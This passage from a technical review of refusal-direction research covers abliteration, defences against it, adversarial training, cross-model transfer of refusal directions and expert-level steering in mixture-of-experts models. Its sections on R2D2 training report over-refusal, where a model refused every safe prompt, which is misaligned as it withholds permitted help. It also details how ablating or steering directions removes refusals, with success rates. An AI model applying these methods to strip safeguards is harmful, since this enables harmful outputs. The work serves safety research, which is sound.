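The evidence from these three runs supports the existence claim and, with the reservations above, the correspondence claim. It counts against a strict version of the shared-computation claim, because the steps from a jailbreak prompt to a score differ from run to run. Every model had the same safety training, so the experiment can't show whether a single direction recurs because of that training.

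### When the direction appears, and what shapes it

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) follows OLMo-2 1B through post-training, using the checkpoints Ai2 published after each stage. The base model rarely refused, and ablating one direction had almost no effect on it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the harmful test prompts, and ablation reduced those refusals. Ablation had a larger effect at the later checkpoints, although their directions were closely aligned with the one from fine-tuning. The stages differ in both data and objective, so the comparison can't show which of these strengthened the effect.

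Adding a direction to a model can help show whether pretraining has already prepared a direction that post-training then uses. Ablation in the base model can't show this, because it can't reduce refusals that the model doesn't make. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) estimated a direction in the base version of Llama-3.1 8B and added it to a fine-tuned version, which then refused 85% of inputs. The addition had less effect on the final chat version. The usual selection procedure also chose the same layer in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen model. At least in Llama, then, fine-tuning seems to have used something already present in the base model.

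Labunets also proposes a reason why refusal ends up along one line. Refusals in training data often start with the same word, such as "I". When training makes a reply more likely to begin with word *r*, it pushes the activation at the last layer in the direction

**w**ᵣ − Σₖ pₖ**w**ₖ

where **w**ₖ is the vector the model uses to score word *k* as the next word and pₖ is the probability it currently gives that word. If every refusal begins with the same word, the first term is the same for every training example, so all the pushes share a common component.

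Labunets measures how concentrated the changes are using the stable rank, which is 1 when every change lies along a single line and grows as they spread out. For the list of opening words, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common opening. It is 1 if all 80 refusals in a set begin with "I", and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 openings. Inside the model, the activations on harmful prompts, measured as differences from the average activation on harmless prompts, had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

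Labunets tested this idea by fine-tuning copies of the chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of different openings in the training refusals varied from 1 to 16 across copies, and Labunets compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and ablating one direction removed fewer of their refusals. Young cites this experiment in connection with OLMo-3.1.

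The evidence comes from only one small model, which had already learned to refuse before the experiment, and the effect of ablation varied during training. Labunets removed only one direction, so the varied copies might stop refusing if several were removed. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a feature of the safety data can affect how well a single direction controls refusal.

The order of training can also matter. Son and colleagues trained their three models further on safety refusals and knowledge refusals, trying both orders. When they taught safety refusals first, the models lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly. When knowledge refusals came first, the models kept these abilities and still gave both kinds of refusal.

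### Safety training during pretraining

Developers can also introduce safety earlier, by changing the pretraining text. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested six versions of SmolLM2 1.7B pretrained on different text. One learned from unfiltered text and another from text that a classifier had rated safe. The other four also learned from unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones. Some of these four were given tags marking harmful content, examples of refusals, or both.

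Agnihotri and colleagues removed one direction from each model's activations and counted how many of 50 harmful prompts it refused before and after. The version whose only safety data was rewritten passages refused the most prompts beforehand but lost many of its refusals. The versions that also had tags or refusal examples lost fewer, and the version with every kind of safety data lost the fewest. The researchers conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads refusal more widely inside the model, while refusal examples alone leave it fragile.

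The first part of that conclusion fits the results, but the second goes beyond them. None of the six versions had refusal examples without the other ingredients, and adding refusal examples to rewritten passages made the model harder to disrupt. With 50 prompts per model, a ten-point difference between two versions could be due to chance.

The direction itself may have a more serious problem. According to the paper, the researchers subtracted each group's average from its activations and then took the direction along which the remaining activations varied most. But subtracting the averages removes the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which is what difference-in-means measures. Unless the code differs from this description, the study removed a direction that reflects variation among prompts of the same kind. This could explain why Qwen3's refusals did not fall here, although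 Hadetskyi and colleagues' edit greatly reduced them in Qwen3 8B.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly alters a model's inputs or activations to provoke harmful replies and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of Mistral 7B, one given ordinary fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset and one trained with R2D2, a method that trains the model to refuse jailbreak prompts and keeps updating those prompts during training.

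| Training step | Jailbreak success, ordinary | Jailbreak success, R2D2 | Refusal of safe prompts, ordinary | Refusal of safe prompts, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.5% | 0% | 6.4% | 100% |
| 100 | 57.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 100% |
| 250 | 58.8% | 3.5% | 7.6% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 57.8% | 25.0% | 7.6% | 22.8% |

At first, the R2D2 model resisted every jailbreak prompt because it refused everything, including safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. As it began to answer safe prompts again, it also became easier to jailbreak. The table uses the same jailbreak prompts at every checkpoint. When Lan and colleagues generated new prompts for each checkpoint, those prompts succeeded 41.5% of the time at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500.

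Lan and colleagues also tracked the best single direction for controlling refusal. In the R2D2 model, this direction was in a late layer until step 100 and in an early layer afterwards. The move can't explain the model's resistance to jailbreaks, because the model was most resistant before the move. In the ordinary model, the direction moved to an early layer sooner, yet that model was never resistant. The number of dimensions stayed close to 1.24 throughout, so R2D2 didn't make refusal harder to disrupt by spreading it over more directions. The experiment had one training run per method, and the methods used different data.

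Removing the direction at the late R2D2 checkpoints made the model refuse more, including on safe prompts, which is the opposite of the usual effect. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that in Llama-3 8B, harmless prompts don't score near zero along the refusal direction, so setting the score to zero doesn't necessarily make a harmful prompt look harmless. This could explain such a reversal. Suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds −5, and harmful prompts average −2 while harmless ones average −10. Refusal then depends entirely on this score, but ablation sets every score to zero, so the model refuses everything. A researcher who looked only for a fall in refusals would wrongly conclude that the direction had nothing to do with refusal.

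Other kinds of adversarial training have had different effects. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2 7B on 520 harmful requests. After ablation, the original chat model refused 20.4% of the requests, a version trained with altered input vectors refused 38.1%, and a version trained with altered activations at an early layer (latent adversarial training) refused 16.9%. The difference between the original model and the latent adversarial version could be due to chance, but the rate for the version trained with altered input vectors is clearly higher.

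Ablation worked best at layer 14 in all three versions, whereas the best layer changed in the R2D2 experiment. Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions. The first two explained about 74% of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54% in the original model. The direction from the latent adversarially trained model was the most effective of those tested in all three versions.

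### Refusals that survive ablation

Other researchers have designed safety training to withstand ablation. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models on extended refusals, which spread the refusal across more of the reply. Editing out the refusal direction lowered refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in the ordinary models, to as little as 13.6% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. After the extended training, the same edit lowered refusal rates by at most 9.1 points, and every model still refused more than 90% of harmful requests. The training lowered MMLU scores by 0.5 to 1.3 points. However, all the models with extended refusals wrote some incoherent text after the edit, while the ordinary models stayed coherent, so part of the remaining refusal may reflect general damage to the models.

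*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method intended to give a model several refusal mechanisms, each able to cause a refusal if the others fail. The method finds the directions the model uses to refuse, disables all of them, and trains the model to refuse without them, so that it has to develop another way.

But a model can also withstand ablation without having changed how it refuses. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) adds a small set of decoy parameters to a released model without changing its weights. In Llama-3 8B, this reduced the success rate of standard ablation on harmful requests from 85% to 1.8%, and the rate was below 10% in all six model families tested. *INSEP* (2026) trains a model so that harmful and harmless prompts differ less along the difference-in-means direction, which makes that direction harder to estimate. Either method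 could prevent a search from finding a refusal direction in a model that still refuses reliably.

The effect of a protection against refusal removal can also depend on the model family. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, made the same kind of protective weight edit to Llama-3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. After an attempt to remove refusal, refusal was 2.2 points higher with the edit than without it in Llama, and 14.7 points higher in Gemma. The edit also did more harm to Gemma's other abilities.

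The extended-refusal result matters most for the existence claim. If it holds up, a model can refuse reliably without depending on one removable direction, and the direction found in so many released models may result from how developers teach refusal. Many developers train on short refusals with similar openings, and Labunets found that such openings concentrate refusal. If so, the success on all thirteen models in the thirteen-model study partly reflects how common such training was.

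The evidence doesn't establish this yet. R2D2 and latent adversarial training both changed the safety training substantially without spreading refusal over more dimensions, and the Llama base model already had a direction that could cause refusals. Researchers could test this directly by training base models from several pretraining runs on either uniform or varied refusals, then counting how many directions they must remove to stop each model from refusing.

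## Carrying a refusal direction from one model to another

Chang and colleagues compared pretraining runs with the same design, training data and safety training, yet a refusal direction from one run worked in another only after a rotation. Models from different developers have much less in common. If a direction from one of them controls refusal in another, that is evidence for the correspondence claim. The result depends heavily on how researchers map one model to the other, because some maps make success almost certain.

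### Why a direction can't simply be copied

Activations have 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1 8B and 3,584 in Zamba2 7B, another open-weight model, so a direction from one can't be applied directly to the other. Even when two models have the same number of dimensions, their axes don't correspond. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared one model's refusal direction, unchanged, with another's and found the two almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.01.

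The failure of a copied direction is therefore weak evidence about whether two models refuse alike. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a vector from LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model that doesn't write its replies word by word, had no effect in Llama-3 8B, and concludes that the vector reflects something specific to diffusion models. But copying also failed between Chang and colleagues' runs, which shared a design, so it would probably fail between most separately trained models.

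Steering vectors and probes also have to be transferred differently, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains. A steering vector is a shift from one activation to another, so it goes through the map from the source model to the target. A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so the transferred probe must give each target activation the same score that the original gives its source counterpart. Suppose the map doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe that adds the two numbers becomes (0.5, 1) to undo the doubling. The two results have a cosine similarity of 0.8. If the map is a rotation, both methods give the same vector. With any other map, evidence that a harm probe transfers isn't evidence that a steering vector does.

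### Four kinds of map

The simplest map uses the vocabulary. Each token has an output vector (its unembedding), which the model uses to score it as the next token. Models with the same tokeniser have the same list of tokens, so a researcher can, without any prompts, fit a linear map that sends each token's vector in one model to its vector in the other. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) had already used output vectors to control a model's style, and reported that a change learned for one model could be converted for another by direct calculation.

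A learned map instead uses activations. The researcher runs the same prompts through both models and stores the activations as the columns of two matrices, X_S for the source and X_T for the target. The map W is the matrix that minimises

‖W X_S − X_T‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term discourages large entries. Some researchers use a non-linear map, which can also bend the space.

A rotation map minimises the same error but must preserve all lengths and angles. If the two models have different widths, it preserves them only on a subspace whose dimension is the smaller width.

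The last kind describes the refusal direction in terms of other concepts. The researcher computes a direction for each concept in both models and writes the source's refusal direction as a weighted sum of the source's concept directions. Applying the same weights to the target's concept directions gives a refusal direction for the target. For example, suppose the source's directions are (1, 0) for danger, (0, 1) for legal language and (3, 2) for refusal, so the weights are 3 and 2. If the target's directions are (0, 1, 0) for danger and (0, 0, 1) for legal language, its refusal direction should be (0, 3, 2).

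### How a map can guarantee its own success

Suppose a researcher fits a linear map on the harmful and harmless prompts that define the refusal direction. Write eᵢ for the map's error on prompt i, which is the target's activation minus the mapped source activation. Averaging over the harmful prompts gives

W μ_S = μ_T − ē_harmful

and averaging over the harmless prompts gives

W ν_S = ν_T − ē_harmless

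Subtracting the second line from the first gives

W(μ_S − ν_S) = (μ_T − ν_T) − (ē_harmful − ē_harmless)

The left side is the source's refusal direction after mapping. The right side is the target's own difference-in-means, minus a correction that shrinks as the map fits better. If both models have 4,096 dimensions, a linear map fitted on fewer than 4,096 prompts, with no penalty on large entries, can normally fit every pair of activations exactly, so the correction is zero. The mapped direction is then the target's own refusal direction, and ablating it repeats the ordinary ablation test.

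This derivation doesn't require the models to be alike. Even if the source model's activations were random numbers, an exact fit would still map their difference to the target model's refusal direction.

In the first section, model A refuses because of described harm and model B because of typical wording. A map fitted on ordinary text carried A's refusal direction, (4, 0), to a vector that does nothing in B. A map fitted on the harmful and harmless prompts has to send (4, 0) to (0, 4), which is B's refusal direction. This transfer succeeds because the map turns A's harm signal into B's wording signal, even though the two models refuse for different reasons.

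Restricting the map to a rotation does not by itself avoid this problem, although Bosco and Srinivasan argue that it does because a rotation has no freedom to synthesise the target's direction. A quarter turn also sends (4, 0) to (0, 4). If harmful and harmless prompts differ more from each other than prompts within each group do, the best-fitting rotation will line up that difference first. A rotation does limit the map in other ways, because it can line up many directions at once only if both models arrange them at similar angles. If the fitting data for A and B had also included ordinary text, a quarter turn would have fitted that text badly.

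Bosco and Srinivasan also had to rescale each dimension before fitting the rotation. This raised the cosine similarities between the mapped directions and the target's own direction from 0.68 and 0.35 to 0.998. The rescaling makes the map more flexible than a pure rotation, and the derivation also predicts a similarity this close to 1.

**Held-out categories.** The same study divided unsafe requests and similarly worded safe ones into eight categories, fitted the rotation and the probes on seven, and tested them on the eighth. On the hardest category, the target's own probe scored 0.78 and the mapped probe 0.75, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Across categories, the two scores had a correlation of 0.99. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a map that had merely found the target's own axis wouldn't score poorly on the same categories as the target's probe. But the target's probe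 was fitted on the same seven categories, so a map that reproduced it would also reproduce its weak results on the eighth.

Holding out categories shows that the map hasn't just memorised prompts. A stricter design would compute the source model's refusal direction only from categories left out of the fitting data, so that the derivation no longer applies directly. But refusals of different kinds share a large common component, so the derivation would still partly guarantee the result.

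A researcher can also fit the map on mismatched prompts, pairing each source activation with the target's activation on a different prompt. When Bosco and Srinivasan did this, the similarity between the mapped direction and the target's own fell from 0.95 to 0.17. Shuffling prompts only within the harmful group and within the harmless group leaves both averages unchanged, so by the derivation the mapped direction should still match. The drop therefore suggests that their shuffle mixed the two groups, which would ruin a map whether or not the models correspond. A shuffle within groups is more informative, because if the map still works, its success came from the grouping and not from matching the models prompt by prompt.

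A random direction from the source model should have no effect in the target, but the map can give it one. Bosco and Srinivasan found that random directions reached a similarity of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction after mapping, so they removed the refusal component from these vectors before using them as controls. The adjusted control shows that a disturbance without any refusal component has little effect, but only the unadjusted control measures how much refusal the map adds on its own. Studies should report both, because in one pair of models the transfer looked unspecific against the unadjusted control.

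The most direct remedy is to fit the map on material unrelated to the concept being moved. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares language and vision models, does this by fitting a rotation on one set of concepts and testing it on others whose names share no word stems with them. It then compares each mapped vector with the target model's own vector, a random direction and a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs.

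### Transfer through vocabulary and through ordinary text

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) tested the vocabulary map on models of different sizes from the same family in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*. They first checked whether the vocabularies were alike by computing the similarity of each pair among 20,000 tokens in each model and correlating these similarities between models. The correlations were high in the GPT-2 family and low for Gemma 2. Some of the Llama 3 models use separate vectors for reading and writing tokens, and in those only the writing vectors matched well.

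They then fitted a linear map on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens and used it to carry steering vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B into the 8B model. The vectors covered seven behaviours, including refusal. In most cases, a mapped vector changed the 8B model's behaviour in much the same way as the model's own vector did. In GPT-2, subtracting a mapped toxicity vector usually reduced toxic text about as much as subtracting the model's own.

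This method avoids that problem, because a map fitted on a list of words contains no harmful or harmless prompts. But the refusal test was mild. The model chose between two written answers, such as saying whether there is a God or saying that it has no personal beliefs. Epifantsev and colleagues found that models answer hazardous questions in multiple-choice form that they refuse in open form, which suggests that such choices are a poor guide to ordinary refusals. Lee and colleagues compared the mapped vectors only with the target model's own vectors and with no steering, so their results don't show what a random vector would have done after the same mapping.

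The paper's explanation of why the method works also limits what a successful transfer shows. Adding a token's output vector to the final activation makes that token more likely, and the residual stream carries earlier additions forward to the end. A vector that mainly promotes certain words should therefore transfer well through the vocabulary. For refusal, the map may be transferring a tendency to produce the opening words of an apology rather than the decision to refuse.

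Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used general web text to fit linear maps between the activations of paired models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. Stitching means running the early layers of one model, mapping their output, and finishing the computation in the later layers of another. Stitching GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium raised next-word prediction error by 11% over GPT-2 medium alone, and stitching Gemma 2 2B into 9B raised it by 39%. The larger model evidently uses information that a linear map can't recover from the smaller model's activations.

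When steering vectors that make a model reply in another language were mapped between the two Gemma models, they worked about as well as the target model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better. Formatting-instruction vectors transferred less well than the language vectors. In GPT-2, features tied to sentence structure transferred consistently, while features tied to meaning mostly transferred either well or badly.

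Chen and colleagues didn't test refusal, but these results suggest that success with one concept only weakly predicts success with another. They also didn't apply their maps to the chat template's special tokens, which don't occur naturally in web text. Most refusal directions come from activations at those tokens.

### Learned maps applied to refusal

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) applied learned maps to safety in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. Later researchers treat the paper as the precedent for moving safety interventions from smaller to larger models, and Bosco and Srinivasan credit it with establishing transfer within one architecture. Bosco and Srinivasan's objection to flexible maps applies to all of this work. If a map is fitted on both harmful and harmless prompts, a successful transfer can't show that the two models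 share a refusal direction.

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) measures how much the fitting data matter. A map fitted only on ordinary questions transferred 54% of the effect of adding a refusal direction and 71% of the effect of ablating it. Random source directions sent through the same map recovered at most 1% and 4% of these effects, respectively. Adding unlabeled harmful and harmless prompts to the fitting data raised the ablation figure to 82%, or 88% with a non-linear map. The figure for addition rose by more than the figure for ablation.

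The improvement has two possible explanations, and both could be true. Ordinary questions may rarely produce the activations that harmful requests do, which leaves the general map with little information about that part of the space. The added prompts may also let the map learn the target's refusal direction directly, since this requires prompts from both groups but no labels. The 54% and 71% figures are therefore better evidence that the models correspond, because a map fitted on ordinary questions can't learn that direction directly.

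Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, also fitted their maps without harmful prompts. They studied tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function, such as one that changes a record. They counted how often a model proposed a call that advanced a harmful request, which a model can do even while refusing in words. They estimated a direction linked to harmful calls in a smaller model, mapped it into a larger one from the same developer, and compared its effect with that of the larger model's own direction. The table shows the percentage-point increase in harmful calls after adding each direction.

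| Pair | Direction from the smaller model | Larger model's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B to 70B | 27.5 | 76.8 |

In the Qwen pair, the mapped direction worked far better than the target model's own direction, so the map can't have succeeded by copying it. The 27B model rarely made harmful calls, so its own direction probably came from too few examples. In Ministral, both effects were small.

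The Llama result is less convincing. A direction built after shuffling the labels, which held no information about which replies were harmful, raised the rate of harmful calls in Llama-3.1 70B by 46.5 points, more than the mapped direction did. Random directions changed the rate in the larger models by at most 1.6 points, but they are too weak a control to show that the mapped direction is specific. Reblitz-Richardson's finding that activations just before the reply occupy few dimensions may explain the difference, because almost any weighted mixture of those activations could overlap with a direction that affects refusal.

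The results also depended on the judge. Two of the judges for Llama-3.1 70B disagreed on 59% of 952 candidate calls. When Bonás and colleagues subtracted the mapped direction to reduce harmful calls, the measured reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points across judges, and they had no human labels to check the judges against.

### A refusal recipe made of twenty concepts

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes that refusal is the same mixture of concepts in every model. Cristofano defined directions for twenty concepts, such as mathematics, legal language, sentiment and deception, each from 50 prompts that express the concept and 50 that contrast with it. The method writes a donor model's refusal direction as a weighted sum of its concept directions, then applies the same weights to the target model's concept directions.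 The preprint states that this requires no harmful prompts or refusal labels for the target model.

The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each target refused, before and after Cristofano removed the reconstructed direction.

| Donor | Target | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | Ministral 3 14B | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Ministral 3 3B | 0.95 | 0.14 |
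| Ministral 3 3B | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Ministral 3 14B | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | "GPT-OSS-20B" | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | GLM-4.6V | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Scores in mathematics and coding changed by at most 1.2 points. Cristofano ran a full set of controls on the model pair with the weakest result, in which refusal fell by 81.0 points. A random direction lowered refusal by 2.1 points, a recipe for mathematics raised it by 1.2, and the correct recipe applied at randomly matched layers lowered it by 5.6. If these results are right, they are the strongest published evidence that refusal directions correspond across models from different developers.

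The most serious doubt comes from the concept definitions in the preprint's appendix. The deception direction is a difference-in-means between harmful and harmless requests, which is close to the usual estimate of a refusal direction. Another concept contrasts replies that comply with replies that refuse, and a third uses stock refusal phrases. Cristofano computed all twenty directions in the target as well as the donor, so the target did process harmful requests and refusal texts, already sorted into groups. A recipe that gives the deception direction a large weight will rebuild something like the target's own refusal direction.

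This is a version of the same problem, and none of the controls addresses it, because a random vector or a mathematics recipe would fail whether or not the problem explains the result. The informative control would be to remove the concepts built from harmful requests and refusals, then test whether the remaining ones still transfer refusal between models.

Cristofano also measured how strongly the refusal directions of Qwen3-VL 2B and Ministral 3 14B project onto each of the twenty concepts, and found a correlation of 0.865 between the two profiles. Here too, some of the agreement comes from the choice of concepts, because any refusal direction estimated from harmful prompts should project strongly onto concepts defined by harmful prompts.

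The method's description is also hard to reconcile with its success. Cristofano first subtracts from the donor's refusal direction the part that the concept directions explain, then writes the result as a mixture of concept directions. If the first step removed that part fully, nothing would be left to write as a mixture. The text mentions "protected" concepts, so the first step may use only some of the twenty concept directions, but the formulas use the same symbol for them in both steps.

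The preprint also reports sampling 300 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 requests in the form that Arditi and colleagues used, and doesn't explain the difference. It describes "GPT-OSS-20B" as a stand-in name for an anonymised internal research model, yet cites OpenAI's documentation for the public model of that name, so the "GPT-OSS-20B" row shouldn't count as evidence about OpenAI's model. The margins of error on the refusal rates are labelled as 95% intervals, but they are about the size of one standard error for 300 prompts. For the rate of 0.14, a 95% margin would be about 0.04, not 0.02. This error wouldn't change any conclusion, because the drops in refusal are so large. But the preprint has one author and relies on one automated judge, so its results need independent repetition before they count as strong evidence.

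### Which claims a successful transfer supports

A successful transfer is evidence that the target model has a refusal direction, but usually no stronger evidence than ablating the target's own direction would give. Transfer is more informative when the ordinary search fails to find an effective direction in the target. For example, Qwen3.5 27B's own direction had almost no effect, but one mapped from a smaller model in the same family had a large effect. Researchers could try the same approach on Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 mini, where single directions had only weak effects, to learn whether these models lack an effective direction or the search failed to find it.

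Transfer gives only indirect evidence about where a model represents refusal, because the researcher has to choose which layers to match. Bonás and colleagues chose the layer that best predicted harmful calls in each model. That layer was at roughly 56% and 63% of the depth in the two Qwen models, 62% and 50% in Ministral, and 81% and 98% in Llama, so matching layers by relative depth would have been a poor rule. Cristofano's shuffled-layer control suggests that the order of the layers matters, since the same directions had little effect at the wrong depths. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) does not assume that each layer corresponds to a single layer in the other model, and it tests refusal transfer with maps trained without refusal data.

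Transfer most directly tests the correspondence claim, provided that the researcher fits the map on unrelated material. The best evidence for the claim is the partial transfer through ordinary questions in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. However, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* warns against reading too much into a successful transfer, because it tests what a direction does in the target model, not whether the two representations are identical. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that control refusal, so a mapped direction can work without being the one the target normally uses. A failed transfer doesn't rule out correspondence either, since the map may be inaccurate in the region that matters.

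Transferring a refusal direction can't establish that two models compute refusal in the same way, because it changes activations at chosen layers and doesn't show how each model produced them. Chang and colleagues' runs had different weak points even though a rotated direction worked in nearly all of their models. To test whether models from different developers share the computation, researchers would have to compare the steps before the refusal signal, starting with whether the same unusual prompts raise or lower that signal in both models.

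## Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the models covered so far are dense, meaning every token passes through every layer in full. Many newer open models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many sub-networks and a token passes through only a few of them. Findings about dense models might not hold for these models, because two requests can use different sub-networks.

### How the design works

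Attention works as it does in a dense model, but a set of parallel MLPs, called experts, replaces the layer's single MLP. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give the standard form in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026). A router, which is a matrix P with one row per expert, turns the token's vector h into one score per expert:

g = Ph

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores. It converts the scores into weights sₑ and adds up the chosen experts' outputs:

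output = Σₑ sₑ MLPₑ(h)

The result then goes into the residual stream, as in a dense model. Some models also have shared experts that process every token.

| Model | Developer | Layers with experts | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Parameters in total | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Ai2 | 16 | 64 | 8 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| GPT-OSS 20B | OpenAI | 24 | 32 | 4 | 20.3 billion | 3.6 billion |
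| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 48 | 128 | 8 | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI | 32 | 8 | 2 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion |

The mixture-of-experts design lets developers build large models that take relatively little compute to run. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026), a study of twelve such models, calls versions with hundreds of experts a mainstream design for open-weight models. Six of the eight largest models that Hadetskyi and colleagues edited used this design, so researchers can't say much about large open models without knowing whether their methods work on it.

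Refusal could arise in at least three ways. Particular experts could write the refusal signal, and the model would stop refusing without them. The router could send harmful requests, but not others, to experts that produce refusals. Or attention and earlier layers could put the signal into the residual stream, where every expert can read it, and the choice of expert would make little difference.

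A toy model shows why these are hard to tell apart. Each token has two numbers: a topic score, which is 3 for a dangerous topic and −3 for an everyday one, and a refusal signal. The router sends the token to expert 1 if the topic score is positive and to expert 2 if it is negative. The model refuses when the refusal signal exceeds 2. A harmful request has the values (3, 4), a harmless question about the same topic has (3, 0), and an everyday question has (−3, 0).

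Harmful requests reach expert 1, and so does the harmless question about the dangerous topic, which the model answers. A researcher who compares harmful requests only with everyday questions, which don't reach expert 1, may mistakenly call it a safety expert. The difference-in-means between harmful requests and everyday questions is (6, 4). Subtracting it from a harmful request gives (−3, 0), which both stops the refusal and moves the token to expert 2.

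### Steering a whole layer and steering one expert

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) tested GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral and OLMoE in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They estimated a refusal direction for each model using Arditi and colleagues' method, subtracted it from the activations, and measured compliance with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. They did this with no system prompt, with a brief instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with Llama-2's long safety prompt.

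A direction taken from the residual stream combines the outputs of attention, the experts and all earlier layers. To isolate the experts, Marbut and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from each expert's output alone. They ran every expert on every prompt, including prompts the router would have sent elsewhere, and then steered with one expert's direction at a time. In one version, the search could choose an expert in any layer if the router favoured or avoided that expert on harmful prompts. In the other, the search had to use the layer and token position of the original direction. The last column of the table converts the paper's percentages back into compliance rates.

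| Model | System prompt | Compliance, no steering | Whole-layer direction | One expert, any layer | One expert, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | None | 10% | 94% | 73% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Brief | 0% | 66% | 74% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Long | 0% | 83% | 28% | 13% |
| Mixtral | None | 46% | 92% | 88% | 45% |
| Mixtral | Brief | 8% | 77% | 21% | 7% |
| Mixtral | Long | 6% | 77% | 72% | 1% |
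| OLMoE | None | 64% | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| OLMoE | Brief | 35% | 94% | 79% | 94% |
| OLMoE | Long | 52% | 93% | 75% | 88% |

The whole-layer direction raised compliance to between 66% and 94% in all nine settings. On average, a single expert's direction reached 78% of the whole-layer compliance rate when the search included the choice of layer, and 54% when it didn't. Combining the directions of all the experts the router chose in one layer gave similar figures, 78% and 61%.

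These percentages divide one compliance rate by another without allowing for the requests the model already answered. Mixtral answered 46% of requests with no system prompt and no steering, so a vector that did nothing would still score 50%. If the comparison starts from each model's unsteered rate, the single-expert averages fall to about 73% and 45%.

The averages also combine results from three models that responded differently. When the search had to use the original layer, a single expert's direction worked almost as well as the whole-layer direction in OLMoE, had no effect in Mixtral, and had an intermediate effect in GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS figures need care because a reply that doesn't comply isn't necessarily a refusal. Across the three system prompts, GPT-OSS refused only 3% of requests under this kind of steering, but 59% of its replies neither refused nor answered, including incoherent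 ones. In Mixtral, 48% of replies were still refusals.

Part of the gap between the two searches may come from how the candidates were selected. The search across layers had far more candidates, and the final choice was based on short replies to 25 prompts. In GPT-OSS without a system prompt, the wider search included the original layer but chose another, where the combined directions of the layer's experts reached 63% of the whole-layer rate, compared with 87% at the original layer. Differences of this size between single rows of the table therefore mean little.

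Recovery at the original layer also fell as the system prompt became more explicit about safety. Averaged over the single-expert and combined versions, it was 76% with no system prompt, 54% with the brief one and 43% with the long one. Measured from the unsteered rates, the fall is smaller, from about 55% to about 35%. Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusals learned in training depend more on the experts, while refusals prompted by a system prompt depend more on attention, which carries information from the system prompt to later tokens. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't isolate attention's contribution.

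### Looking for safety experts in the routing

Other studies look for the experts responsible for refusal by counting how often the router selects each one. The best-known, *SAFEx* (2025), does this for three sets of prompts: plain harmful requests, the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, and harmless requests. It then lists the most frequently used experts for each set. Experts listed for both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks form a detection group, which supposedly recognises harmful content. Experts listed for plain harmful requests but not for jailbreaks form a control group, which supposedly produces the refusal.

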